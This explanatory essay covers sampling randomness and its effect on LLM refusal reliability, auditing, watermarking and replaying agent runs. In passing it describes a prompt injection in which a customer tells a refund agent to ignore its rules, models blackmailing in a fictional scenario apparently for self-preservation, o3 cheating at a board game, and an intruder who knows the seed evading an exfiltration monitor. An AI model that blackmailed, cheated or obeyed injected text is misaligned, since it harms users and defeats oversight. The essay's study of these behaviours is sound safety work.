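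Some services already work roughly this way. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, requests flagged by Anthropic's classifier never reached Claude Fable 5. API users got a refusal, while Anthropic's own apps passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. Anthropic built them to prevent misuse, but a classifier that compares a score with a fixed threshold also makes the same decision on the same text every time, unless the score is so close to the threshold that numerical nondeterminism changes the result.

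Suppose the checker misses 5 percent of harmful requests, always the same ones, and the model fails to refuse on 1 percent of draws for any request that gets through. Over 100 attempts at each request, the model fails to refuse 63 percent of the missed requests at least once. That is 3.2 percent of all harmful requests, compared with 63 percent without the checker. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the model may well misclassify the same requests as harmless.

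The checker repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct decisions. If it wrongly flags a student's harmless question, the student can't get an answer by trying again. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block some legitimate work.

A check on the request alone can also miss harm that appears later. The random choices might turn an innocent request for a thriller into a plot that needs working instructions for a poison. The software therefore also has to check the finished plan, and preferably the answer, but the results of those checks again depend on the random choices. In a long conversation, a harmful purpose may become clear only after several messages. The persona may also cause the model to wrongly refuse a request that passed the check, in which case the software can remove the persona and ask again.

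### Voting on the decision

The other remedy keeps the randomness but doesn't let a single draw decide. The software draws several answers, has a judge label each one as refusing or complying, and follows the majority. If each draw fails independently with probability $p$, five votes give the wrong decision with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

A stricter rule is to help only if all five answers comply, which fails with probability $p^5$.

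| One draw fails | Majority of five fails | All five must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

Majority voting almost eliminates rare failures. For a request with a 1 percent failure rate, the chance of any failure in 100 attempts falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. But voting increases failures on requests where the model fails more than half the time, and those are not unusual. In Larsen's data, the model complied at least half the time in about half of the 454 request-model pairs that produced at least one compliant answer.

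Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions but did not test it as a defence. In the study's sampling experiment on Llama, a single answer matched the majority of all 20 for 92.5 percent of requests. A majority vote of three answers matched it for 95.1 percent, and a vote of ten for 97.8 percent. This slow improvement would be expected when many of the remaining requests are close to an even split.

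A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that voting will help. In Anthropic's coding test, the model failed to refuse in 9.7 percent of runs. If those failures were spread evenly over the requests, five votes would reduce the failure rate to about 0.8 percent. If they all came from six requests that fail every time, voting would not lower the rate.

The stricter rule helps at every failure rate, but it refuses more harmless requests. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless request on 2 percent of draws, the stricter rule refuses it almost 10 percent of the time. Majority voting refuses it less than once in ten thousand times.

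The votes also need to vary in whatever causes the errors. Five draws with the same sampler seed just repeat one vote. With personas, fresh sampling noise may not be enough either. Suppose the model always fails under one persona in ten and never under the others. If the software picks one persona at random and draws all five votes with it, the decision is still wrong 10 percent of the time. If it picks a new persona for each vote, the decision is wrong only when the bad persona comes up at least three times, which happens 0.9 percent of the time. Randomising the input can therefore make refusals more reliable if the majority is taken across the randomised inputs and the errors come from particular personas. It doesn't help when a request misleads the model under every persona.

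Generating five answers takes up to five times as much compute as generating one, though the software can stop as soon as three agree. With a 10 percent failure rate, it stops after 3.3 answers on average. Each answer also needs a label, and a judge that mislabels a certain kind of harmful answer as a refusal will probably do so on all five.

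## What an auditor can check when the random numbers are recorded

Suppose the refund agent from the first section turns down a customer, and the company says that the model denies 1.9 percent of such requests at random and this customer was unlucky. The company gives an auditor a log with the prompt, the answer and the sampler seed. The auditor may want to know whether the company's model wrote that denial from that seed, whether someone picked the seed because it leads to a denial, and whether 1.9 percent is the true rate. The recorded seed helps a great deal with the first question, but by itself it doesn't help with the second, and it helps with the third only if the auditor can run many more draws.

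### Did this model write this answer?

The auditor can check a recorded answer without generating it again. A trusted copy of the model can read the prompt and the answer in a single pass and compute the token probabilities at every position. The auditor then computes the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores, and checks whether the highest-scoring token at each position matches the recorded one. According to *DiFR*, reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. A token mismatch caused by rounding also doesn't carry over to later positions, because the model computes each position from the recorded text rather than from tokens the auditor sampled.

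Even an honest server won't match everywhere, so the auditor needs to know how bad each mismatch is. *DiFR* measures the gap between the noisy score of the token that should have won, $\hat t$, and that of the recorded token, $t$:

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_t + T g_t).$$

In the earlier three-token example, the noisy scores of A, B and C were −0.70, 0.30 and −1.94. If the logged token is B, the gap is 0. If it is A, the gap is 1.00, and rounding is a poor explanation because the typical shift between types of GPU is only about 0.06.

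The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In the *DiFR* tests on three open models, more than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest servers and the checker. To save money, a provider might round the model's parameters to 4 bits each, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the rounded model from the original almost perfectly. Rounding only the stored work from earlier tokens to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. After small changes like this, more than 95 percent of tokens often still match, so most tokens carry no direct evidence. When one of the models ran on several types of GPU, the average gap couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, although giving more weight to rare large gaps helped.

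These checks also catch honest mistakes. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

A company might run the same check continuously on its own servers, to catch an intruder who has taken one over and is leaking the model's parameters by hiding information in the choice of tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied this on four open models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of honest tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm that sounds at every mismatch would be useless. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) had proposed labelling single tokens as safe, suspicious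 or dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that an alarm set to sound at the first dangerous token went off in nearly every honest stream of 250 responses.

Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when responses with wide-gap mismatches are more common than they were on trusted servers, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 200. The chance of ever sounding a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and servers stay like those used to set it up. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, the alarm sounded in every test stream, typically after 6 to 14 responses. An intruder who knew the seed could interfere only where two tokens were nearly tied, and on two of the four models the alarm almost never sounded within 250 responses. A company therefore has good reason to keep the seed away from any part of the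 server that an intruder might control.

### Checking without the seed

Without the seed, A, B and C are all legitimate tokens at their position, and the auditor can only check whether improbable tokens turn up too often. *DiFR* also tested this weaker check. It needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as the check with the seed to detect faults such as rounded parameters, and a dishonest provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until its tokens looked as improbable as the auditor expected.

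Greedy decoding needs no seed, so if a company serves an open model, a customer can send a request at temperature zero and check that every token had the top score or close to it. But the company could use the real model only for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Another approach records part of the model's internal calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal state once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. A checker recomputes them and counts how many differ in size by more than rounding should allow. In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt made at least 67 differ, even when the addition was just a short request to praise tacos. With the limit set at 38 differences, the method caught every changed model,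 prompt and number format tested.

Such a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text. A clerk could type the denial by hand, then run the model over it to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues accept that their method can't inspect the sampling step. Replaying that step with the recorded seed can expose the substitution, because the typed words would rarely match the ones sampled with that seed.

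*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that someone without a GPU can check. In the paper's tests, this fingerprint detected 96 percent of tampering and TOPLOC detected 83 percent. TOPLOC had a perfect record in the tests by Ong and colleagues, so detection rates evidently depend a good deal on the kind of tampering tested. Neither method proves that the whole calculation was correct. A full cryptographic proof can, but one such system, zkLLM, needed about half an hour of computation per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer.

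*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs more sparingly, requiring them only for runs that an auditor picks. The provider publishes a binding fingerprint of the full-precision model in advance and saves the raw scores behind each choice during a run. If the run is picked, the provider must prove that the choices follow from the saved scores and show how far those scores are from the full-precision model's scores. The two sets of scores don't have to be equal, because the proof allows for rounding.

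Replays with *DiFR* and TOPLOC require the model's parameters, so anyone can audit a company that serves an open model, but only the vendor, or someone the vendor trusts with the parameters, can audit Claude or GPT-6. The log must also identify the exact model. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) describes an archive of test data that was made without recording which revision of the model produced it, and the revision could not be determined later.

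The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) records the model, temperature and seed, but by default it keeps only a hash of each prompt and response to protect private information. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data, and finding other data with the same hash is infeasible. An auditor can therefore use the hashes to confirm that a transcript kept elsewhere is genuine. Without such a transcript, the auditor has no prompts to rerun.

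### When only the text survives

Text copied from a chatbot to a website comes with no log. *Watermarking* can make up for this by replacing sampling noise with numbers that the decoder computes from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute these numbers again.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, designed a scheme of this kind while working at OpenAI in 2022. For every possible next token $i$, the key and the preceding tokens give a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 that looks random. The decoder picks the token with the largest value of

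$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that this is also the token with the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$, which wins the race described in the section on the mathematics. The scheme is therefore Gumbel-max sampling with keyed numbers, and each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is the same as usual.

The chosen tokens tend to have high values of $r$, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ over the text. In ordinary text, this averages 1 per token. If the model had two equally likely tokens at each step, the average rises to 1.5, and 200 tokens would total about 300, compared with 200, plus or minus 14, for ordinary text. If the model was certain of every token, the average stays at 1 and the text carries no mark. Watermarking therefore depends on token entropy, which post-training often reduces, and an answer that is "Marcus" practically every time provides little evidence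 of the key.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament instead. The decoder draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and uses keyed numbers to pick the winner of each match until one token remains. In a trial on about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers almost equally.

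Such ratings cover one answer at a time, and watermarking can reduce variety between answers without making any single answer worse. If the key and the prompt stay the same, Aaronson's rule repeats the whole answer, just as a reused sampler seed does. A thousand people who ask for a character's name would all get the same one, at any temperature. That name would be Clara for about 64 percent of keys and Osric for 2 percent.

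A decoder can avoid this by using fresh noise for the first few tokens, or wherever it has used the same context before. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a context repeats within a response. Each skipped token weakens the mark, so a service has to trade detection against variety. The problem is worse if the numbers depend on very little context. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* examines a benchmark in which the numbers depend on a single earlier token, so the same token always produces the same numbers, although each number looks uniformly random on its own. A persona in the prompt still helps, because it changes the probabilities even when the keyed numbers stay the same.

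### Was the draw honest?

The company could pass a replay check in the refund case even if it had cheated by choosing the seed. With a 1.9 percent chance of denial per seed, an employee who wanted to deny this customer would need to try about 52 seeds on average to find one that produces a denial. The log would then contain the model's real answer for the recorded seed, so a replay would match it. For an outcome with a 5 percent chance, trying a hundred seeds would produce it at least once 99.4 percent of the time.

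*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) distinguishes two ways to cheat with random numbers. *Grinding* means trying many seeds and using the best, as the employee did. *Selective abort* means discarding an unwelcome result and forcing a new draw, perhaps by blaming a server crash. One redraw raises the chance of getting the 5 percent outcome to 9.75 percent.

Cryptographers spent years on the same problem with the seeds behind a widely used US standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets computers sign messages and check signatures. Everyone who uses a standard curve relies on the same published parameters. The US standards agency NIST adopted its curves in 2000, each with a seed that was hashed to produce one of the curve's parameters. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds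 without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

Standards bodies recommended such curves as "verifiably random", but anyone who checked one was verifying only the hash. The BADA55 Research Team spent about two days grinding on 41 graphics cards and found curves that passed all the usual security checks and had a hashed parameter beginning with BADA55EC. A fair draw would begin that way about once in 4.3 billion times. Someone who knew of a secret weakness could have searched for a curve with that weakness in the same way.

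In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the origin of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. Before that, the best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) checked Claude's answer with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary pseudorandom generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The program that chose the seeds took twenty bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The seed of the P-256 curve was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

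About half of the seeds that seem to qualify never appeared in the standards, and Valsorda found no rule that explains which ones were left out. He therefore calculated the most choice the NSA could have had. If it could have picked any second in two years and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates each time, it would have had about a billion options (30 bits). The best-known proposal for a backdoor of this kind needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options.

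A billion options would still be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million, but more than 25 years of research would probably have exposed a weakness that common. How random the seeds looked was never good evidence either way. Cryptographers are reassured because the newly found procedure left little room for choice and because years of research have found nothing wrong with the curves.

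### Fixing the dice in advance

The NSA could have avoided the suspicion by publishing its procedure and the date of the draw in advance. A company can do something similar with a *commitment*. It combines the sampler seed with a long random number, so that nobody can guess the seed, and publishes a hash of the two. Later it reveals the seed and the number, and anyone can check that the seed hasn't changed.

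If the company already knows the customer's prompt, it can try a hundred seeds and commit to one that leads to a denial. It should therefore commit before it sees the prompt, or share control of the seed. For example, the company commits to one number, the customer sends another, and the sampler seed is the hash of both. Neither side can choose the result alone, but the company still sees it first and could discard it by claiming that the server crashed. Numbering every request in advance and investigating every gap makes that excuse harder to use.

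A *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes random numbers on a schedule, removes the need for the customer's number. One example is drand, which several organisations run together. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to its data, a later number from drand determines which records the auditor will see, and the auditor recomputes the selection. The beacon's numbers must be unpredictable before their scheduled time, and anyone must be able to verify them afterwards. Random numbers from the Ethereum blockchain don't meet this standard, because some participants can bias them. Waiting for a beacon delays every answer, so beacons suit tests and audits better than live chat.

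*VeriLLM* (2025) applies the same order of events to checks on a model's internal calculations. Several computers each commit to their results, and a hash of all the commitments decides which positions to inspect. When it commits, a computer that has falsified its work can't know which positions will be inspected. But if the computers post their commitments one after another, the last one could try several versions of its commitment until the inspection misses the false part. An outside beacon would prevent this.

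For live requests, a *verifiable random function* may be more practical. *RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, defines it as a function that takes an input and a secret key and returns a random-looking output with a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, and the key holder can't find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same input. A company could compute the sampler seed for request 412 by applying the function to the number 412. Customers couldn't predict the seed, and the company couldn't swap it for another.

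If the company controls the input, it could still search for one that gives a result it likes. If the input includes a timestamp, the company can wait for a second that gives such a result, so a simple counter is safer. It could also generate many keys and keep one that gives good results for the inputs that matter. Mixing in a beacon number published after the company has chosen its key would prevent this. Goldberg and colleagues warn that some verifiable random functions guarantee a single output for each input only if the key holder generated the key honestly, and that users must not rely on those versions where they fear it didn't. A verifiable random function also proves only that the sender computed the number correctly. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that someone who receives a random number from a remote source can't normally tell whether it is fresh or came from the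 physical process the sender claims.

The same methods work for conditioning seeds, including on commercial models whose vendors control the sampler. A beacon number can pick the persona or plan from a list, but the software must commit to the full list and its order before the number appears. Otherwise, someone could reorder the list afterwards to choose the result. The prompt must also be committed in advance, whether the randomness comes from sampling noise or a seed, because an employee could otherwise reword the instructions until an honest seed produces a denial.

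### How often does it fail?

One honest replay shows what happened in one case but gives little information about how often the refund agent denies a request. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs many fresh draws. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 answers and sees no denials. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.1 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, $n$ draws without a denial give an upper limit of about $3/n$. A single denial among the 3,000 draws would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

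This is a modest guarantee for a large service, because a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day at ten million requests a day. An auditor would need about 3 million draws without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

The draws also have to be independent. If the auditor tests 30 prompts a hundred times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the 3,000 draws contain no more information than 30. The limit on the failure rate is then 9.5 percent of prompts. Reusing one sampler seed throughout similarly weakens the evidence. Grinding is possible here too, because a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time passes a test of 3,000 draws once in twenty attempts. A company that quietly runs the test twenty times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. It should therefore commit to the seeds for a safety test, just as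 it should for a refund.

A short list of conditioning seeds allows a stronger result, because an auditor can test every seed. If the software uses ten personas with greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, ten runs show every output the system can produce for a given prompt. Changing even one word of the prompt requires ten more runs. If the system also uses sampling noise, as the newest commercial models do, the auditor needs a separate set of draws for each persona. There are too many long random strings to test them all even without sampling noise, since ten capital letters allow 141 trillion combinations.

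When the auditor can't run every input and failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling, it may help to look where they are likely. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave small models random inputs and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the input, and tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare token. Their most successful approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a changed distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

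$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right],$$

where $p$ is the original distribution. Suppose one persona comes up once in 10,000 requests and always causes a failure. The tester can use it in one test out of ten and count each failure as a thousandth of one, which gives the correct rate of 0.01 percent after far fewer runs. But the tester has to suspect the right persona. If $q$ hardly ever includes the dangerous inputs, the estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the results will give a warning.

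*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of work to full-sized chat models. For each test prompt, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which can be tiny but above zero even when no harmful answer appears in the test. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added prompts, so they could extend the trend to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts held up for sets as much as a thousand times larger. The method assumes that real users send the same kind of prompts as the test, which is a weak assumption if some users are trying to cause a failure.

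### What companies must record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

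After the 2026 amendments, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 12 doesn't mention sampler seeds or require that runs be repeatable, so a company could probably comply with a log that an auditor can read but can't replay.

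## Replaying and overseeing an agent over many steps

An agent's log has to record more than a chatbot's. The refund agent acts between model calls, and the result of each action changes what the model reads next.

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. Each round starts with the agent's state, which includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored notes, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database and the clock. The software builds a prompt from this state, and the model and decoder produce text. A parser turns the text into an action, and a tool carries it out and returns an observation. The software then updates the state, and the next round begins.

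Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order A173. In one run, the model calls the order-lookup tool, finds that the courier lost the parcel, and pays the refund. In another, the decoder samples a different token at the start of the tool's name, so the model escalates the request and the customer waits for a human. Given the probabilities in the first section, two runs choose different actions at this step 53 percent of the time. A different token in a chatbot's answer may change only the wording, but here it changes the action and therefore what the agent reads afterwards.

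The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's layers of variation to the refund agent.

| Where variation enters | Example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The decoder picks escalation instead of a lookup | The same model, prompt, settings and generator state |
| Model computation | A busier server changes the last digits of a score | Exact arithmetic, or the recorded text |
| Building the prompt | A search finds an older refund policy | The finished prompt |
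| Parsing and control | A timeout triggers a second attempt | The same parser, rules and timing |
| Tools and the outside world | The order record has changed | Recorded tool results or a snapshot |

They add a sixth layer for the business outcome, such as whether the customer gets the money. Variation from all the other layers affects it, and no seed controls it directly.

A sampler seed fixes only the token sampling, not the web pages and database rows that the agent reads. Suppose the agent handles the case on Monday, the courier finds the parcel on Tuesday, and an auditor reruns the agent on Wednesday. The same seed and prompt produce the same lookup, but the lookup now returns "delivered", so the agent's later steps follow from different context. A logged persona has the same limit, since it restores only part of the prompt.

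### How quickly runs drift apart

Suppose each step of a repeat run has a 1 percent chance of differing from the original. The chance that all steps match in a 50-step run is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605, so 39 percent of repeat runs diverge somewhere. Over 200 steps, 87 percent do. The formula treats every step as equally likely to differ, but real runs tend to diverge near the beginning.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had three open models repair bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each model attempted every problem ten times in each of two agent programs at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the median was token 56, so greedy decoding delayed the divergence but didn't prevent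 it.

Two greedy runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, matched for 93 tokens. Then one wrote a plan to search for a certain piece of code, searched a single file, and put its patch in the wrong place. The other wrote a plan to check the source code in general, searched a whole directory, and fixed the bug.

Even with a persona and greedy decoding, a replay of a long run on an ordinary server would therefore probably diverge from the original. Greedy decoding can also make an agent worse. In the simpler agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. The third model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at temperatures 0.2 and 0.

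The gap between the best and worst of ten identical benchmark runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the configurations. Results on single problems varied much more. In the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but 15.5 percent all five times.

An agent's average score over many tasks can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 points over three runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similarly small spread in GLM-5.1's overall score over five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, though the testers had reset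 the software to the same starting state.

A company with a single task cares more about this spread than about a benchmark average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. Someone who compared two pairings by running each three times would have ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the comparison.

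*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task to measure how consistent their results were. A model that succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs on a task gets a consistency score of $(2p-1)^2$ for that task. The score is 1 when every run has the same result, 0 when half succeed, and 0.36 when four out of five succeed. Even the newest models had modest average scores. The agents usually took the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

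Variation in an agent's path can also be a sign that its answer is wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. Depending on the model, agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time when they took at most two different paths on a question, and 41 to 65 percent when they took four or more. Differences in question difficulty explain much of that gap. Voting over three runs added at most 2 points, far less than it often adds for single answers, because an agent that starts with the wrong search tends to repeat the mistake in other runs. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87 or 88 percent for three of the models, but left about four in ten questions unanswered.

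An overseer who compares only final decisions can miss differences in what the agent did. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data errors three times each. It gave the same decision all three times in 84 percent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 percent. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that alerts a human.

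### One random draw or fifty

With sampling noise, the agent draws new random numbers at every step. With a conditioning seed, the software can make one draw before the run starts, for example to choose a persona, and keep the result in every prompt. This changes how mistakes cluster. Suppose sampling gives each of 50 steps an independent 1 percent chance of a wrong action, while a greedy agent is randomly given one of a hundred personas, one of which makes every action wrong.

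| | New noise at every step | One persona per run |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong actions per run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs with at least one wrong action | 39% | 1% |
| Wrong actions in an affected run | 1.3 | 50 |

A reviewer who reads a few complete runs will probably see a mistake under sampling but miss the bad persona. Testing all hundred personas would find it, but until then it can do more damage, because one run can issue fifty wrong refunds. Real agents fall between these extremes, since an early sampled mistake stays in the agent's history and can affect later steps.

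Sampling noise at each step can reproduce the behavior of a single random plan only while the agent remembers its earlier steps, which is a condition of Kuhn's theorem. During long tasks, many agents replace old messages with a summary. If the summary omits the persona, the agent may start behaving differently partway through the task, so the software should include the persona in the prompt at every call.

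### Recording a run

For either kind of randomness, a log needs the complete prompt of every call, the exact model version, the decoding settings, the tool definitions, the parser's version, every tool result and error, and every clock time the agent read. If the agent uses sampling noise, the log also needs the generator's seed or state at each call. If the agent uses a conditioning seed, the log also needs the full persona or plan and the list it came from.

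Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent a temperature. When the parser could not find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the log did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The software also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed between runs, leaving the tool results blank. A log should therefore include the request as sent, the model's raw text, and the decision the software parsed from it.

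Vendors rarely reveal the sampler's state, and the arithmetic may not repeat exactly anyway, so replay tools usually store the model's answers instead of recomputing them. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay". Re-execution sends the recorded inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. Reconstruction rebuilds the old run from a sealed record, and the result matches the original exactly if the software uses the stored answers in place of new ones.

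*The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each answer under a hash of the entire request, so a replay can reuse it only for an identical request. A strict replay fails if part of the program has read the clock, and the error identifies the event. For teams of agents, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also requires a record of the order in which the software scheduled them, because agents that finish in a different order may read different messages.

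Playing back the whole recording of a failed run can't show whether a bug fix would have prevented the failure, because the new code never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for testing such fixes. It records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. The developer then chooses which of these to run live with the new code, and the tool takes the rest from the recording.

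In one test case, an agent mistook an order's identification number for the size of the refund. The old refund tool pays that amount, but the new one has a cap on payments and rejects the request when the replay feeds it the model's recorded mistake. In another case, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer had asked to sell about $1,000 worth.

The method gave the right verdict on all six of Chawla and Koul's cases. They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The tests detected 51 of them, while playing back everything detected none. None of the changes that the tests missed would have let the recorded mistake through. Recording took 23 microseconds per call. Each case had only three steps and used a simulated model, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it works on a fifty-step run. If the agent reads a database through code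 that the developer forgot to mark, the replay reads the live database without warning.

New code may also lead the agent to make a request that the original run never made, so the recording contains no response to it. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle this. The software could stop, or answer from a frozen copy of the database. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts an agent's inputs into those that are deterministic, those that can be saved as snapshots, and those that can't be captured, and excludes the last kind from its replay guarantee. Even a perfect replay shows only that the run is consistent with its recorded inputs, so it can't reveal that the order database was wrong.

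### What happened and what was likely

If the agent paid a wrong refund, a perfect replay shows the same refund every time, so the overseer can't learn from it whether the error is rare or common. To estimate how often it happens, the overseer can restore the state before a chosen step, sample a new decision, let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times. If 30 of 100 continuations end in a wrong refund, the chance of one from that point is about 30 percent, give or take 9 percentage points.

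In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) redraws an agent's run from different steps to find the one that caused a failure. In the main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and calls the refund tool. Suppose the agent pays the wrong refund in 30 of 100 runs redrawn from the lookup, 30 of 100 redrawn from the decision, and all 100 redrawn from the tool call. Redrawing from the lookup changes the outcome as much as redrawing from the decision only because it redraws the decision too. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

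Some failures happen only when an agent makes two separate mistakes. Shah's second method handles these by comparing many combinations of fixed and redrawn steps and dividing the blame among the steps. In a test where two steps were equally responsible, it gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45. Both methods passed tests on simple artificial systems with known causes, which is necessary but is little evidence of their accuracy on real agents.

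The same idea applies within a model's written reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and drew 100 new continuations from each sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival made almost no difference to the final decision, even when the idea never came up again. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. An overseer who read a single transcript would have seen self-preservation given as a motive, though it apparently didn't cause the blackmail.

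Macar and colleagues also tried changing decisions by inserting new sentences, such as an ethical doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from elsewhere had little effect, while sentences the model produced at that point had a much larger effect. Rewriting a step by hand can therefore make it look less important than it was.

Commercial services often don't let customers restart a model in the middle of an answer. Gerson and Aditya therefore redrew whole actions, 20 times from before each action and 20 times from after it. They studied OpenAI's o3 playing a board game that it could win by buying a hint or by cheating. In the runs they examined, trying to read the opponent's program made o3 more likely to cheat, even though the attempt failed and gave it no information. The evidence is moderate at best, because they redrew only four o3 runs and 20 draws leave a margin of error of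 about 20 percentage points.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 100 continuations from every step of a 50-step run means generating 127,500 steps. The overseer needs simulated tools as well, because continuations that used the real ones could issue thousands of real refunds.

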